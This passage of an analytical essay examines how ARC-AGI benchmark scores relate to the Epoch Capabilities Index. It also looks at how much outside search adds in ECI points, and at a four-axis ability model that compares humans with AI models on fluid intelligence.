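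ARC-AGI-3 would allow a cleaner test because it is not one of the benchmarks used to calculate ECI. One could fit its scores against ECI, using the Standard harness for every model. The slope would probably be very steep. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% eight weeks later. If OpenAI's models improved at the frontier's average pace, they gained about two ECI points in that time, which implies a slope of about 1.5, at least four times that of ARC-AGI-2. The true slope may be lower, because one company's new model can easily gain more than the average.

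### The value of search in ECI points

The missing-ingredient view predicts a second, higher curve for systems that have the missing mechanism. On ARC-AGI-1, language models on their own lie near one curve, and models run inside a search procedure lie above it. Greenblatt's program sampling raised GPT-4o's score by 2.7 on the logistic scale. At a slope of 0.21 per ECI point, that equals 13 ECI points, or a year of progress at the frontier. Berman's loop raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by the equivalent of about nine ECI points.

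By the same conversion, Poetiq's loop added the equivalent of only three or four points to Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. Threshold catch-up predicts this kind of decline. But a table compiled by IntuitionLabs lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1% alone and 95.1% inside an evolutionary search built by the company Imbue, which would be equivalent to a gain of five to seven points. Imbue reported the higher score itself, and the table doesn't show whether the two results come from the same tasks. On present evidence, outside search helped less in 2025 and 2026 than in 2024, but it still helped.

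Specialised systems can't be placed on either curve. The Tiny Recursive Model can't take the other tests, so it has no general score. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own domain. The single curve therefore describes only general-purpose models without outside help.

### Four axes instead of one

In September 2026, researchers published a version of the index with four abilities per model instead of one. They had been adding human scores to the single-ability scale and found that people didn't fit. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI-1 and on VPCT, a visual physics test, but near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Skilled people from other fields score 22% on GPQA's hardest version, where guessing would give 25%. Many models show the opposite pattern. If a single ability determined all these scores,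 whoever did better on one test would also do better on the others.

Their model replaces the single capability with a weighted sum:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − d)

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities, the weights w depend on how much the benchmark draws on each ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from guessing. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which the test-taker needs all the abilities a benchmark draws on at once, but the fit did not converge.

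They named each axis after the benchmarks most closely aligned with it. ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-1 and VPCT define the fluid intelligence axis. The other axes are scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and one made up mostly of old question-answering tests. The four-axis model predicts left-out scores far better than a single axis does, by about 1,000 on a logarithmic measure with a standard error of 33. This is the best statistical evidence that ARC measures something distinct. But the comparison includes people as well as models, so it doesn't show how much the extra axes improve predictions for models alone.

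A separate axis for people also doesn't imply that models develop the abilities separately. Height and weight are different measurements, but both rise as a child grows. Fluid and scientific ability could likewise rise and fall together across the models in the ARC-AGI-1 table. One curve would then describe the models well, even though describing people takes a second axis.

The data are very thin. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks have a score, and the average test-taker has about six. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The researchers added two assumptions. One requires experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and similarly for other human groups. The other favors placing each new release in a model family above the one before. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same axes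 but still differed on where to place people. The best models have passed the average person in fluid intelligence in six of the runs but not in the other four.

That second result is hard to reconcile with the puzzle scores. By July 2026 the best model had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 60% for the average person in the data. Even that human baseline may be too high. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates a human average of 53% or lower, because on average about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each semi-private task solved it. On ARC-AGI-1, the average person's score in the data is 77%, although the study of online workers found 60% on the evaluation tasks with two attempts. The human side of the axis probably depends on VPCT, where the average human score is 99.9%, based on three volunteers.

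The estimates for human groups above the average are based on even less evidence. The model projects that AI will match domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028, but no expert or top-performer group in the data took VPCT or either version of ARC. These groups are placed on the axis mainly by assuming that they are at least as good as other people, so the dates are not very reliable.

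The researchers wrote at the end of August, just before GPT-6 Astra appeared. Its 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 would change their findings little, because it was only slightly above the July record. Its ARC-AGI-3 results might change them more, because ARC Prize found it more efficient there than the median player. If ARC-AGI-3 scores correlated with the fluid axis, the best models might already be above most of the human groups. If they correlated with the agentic axis instead, ARC-AGI-3 would be measuring a different ability from the first two versions.
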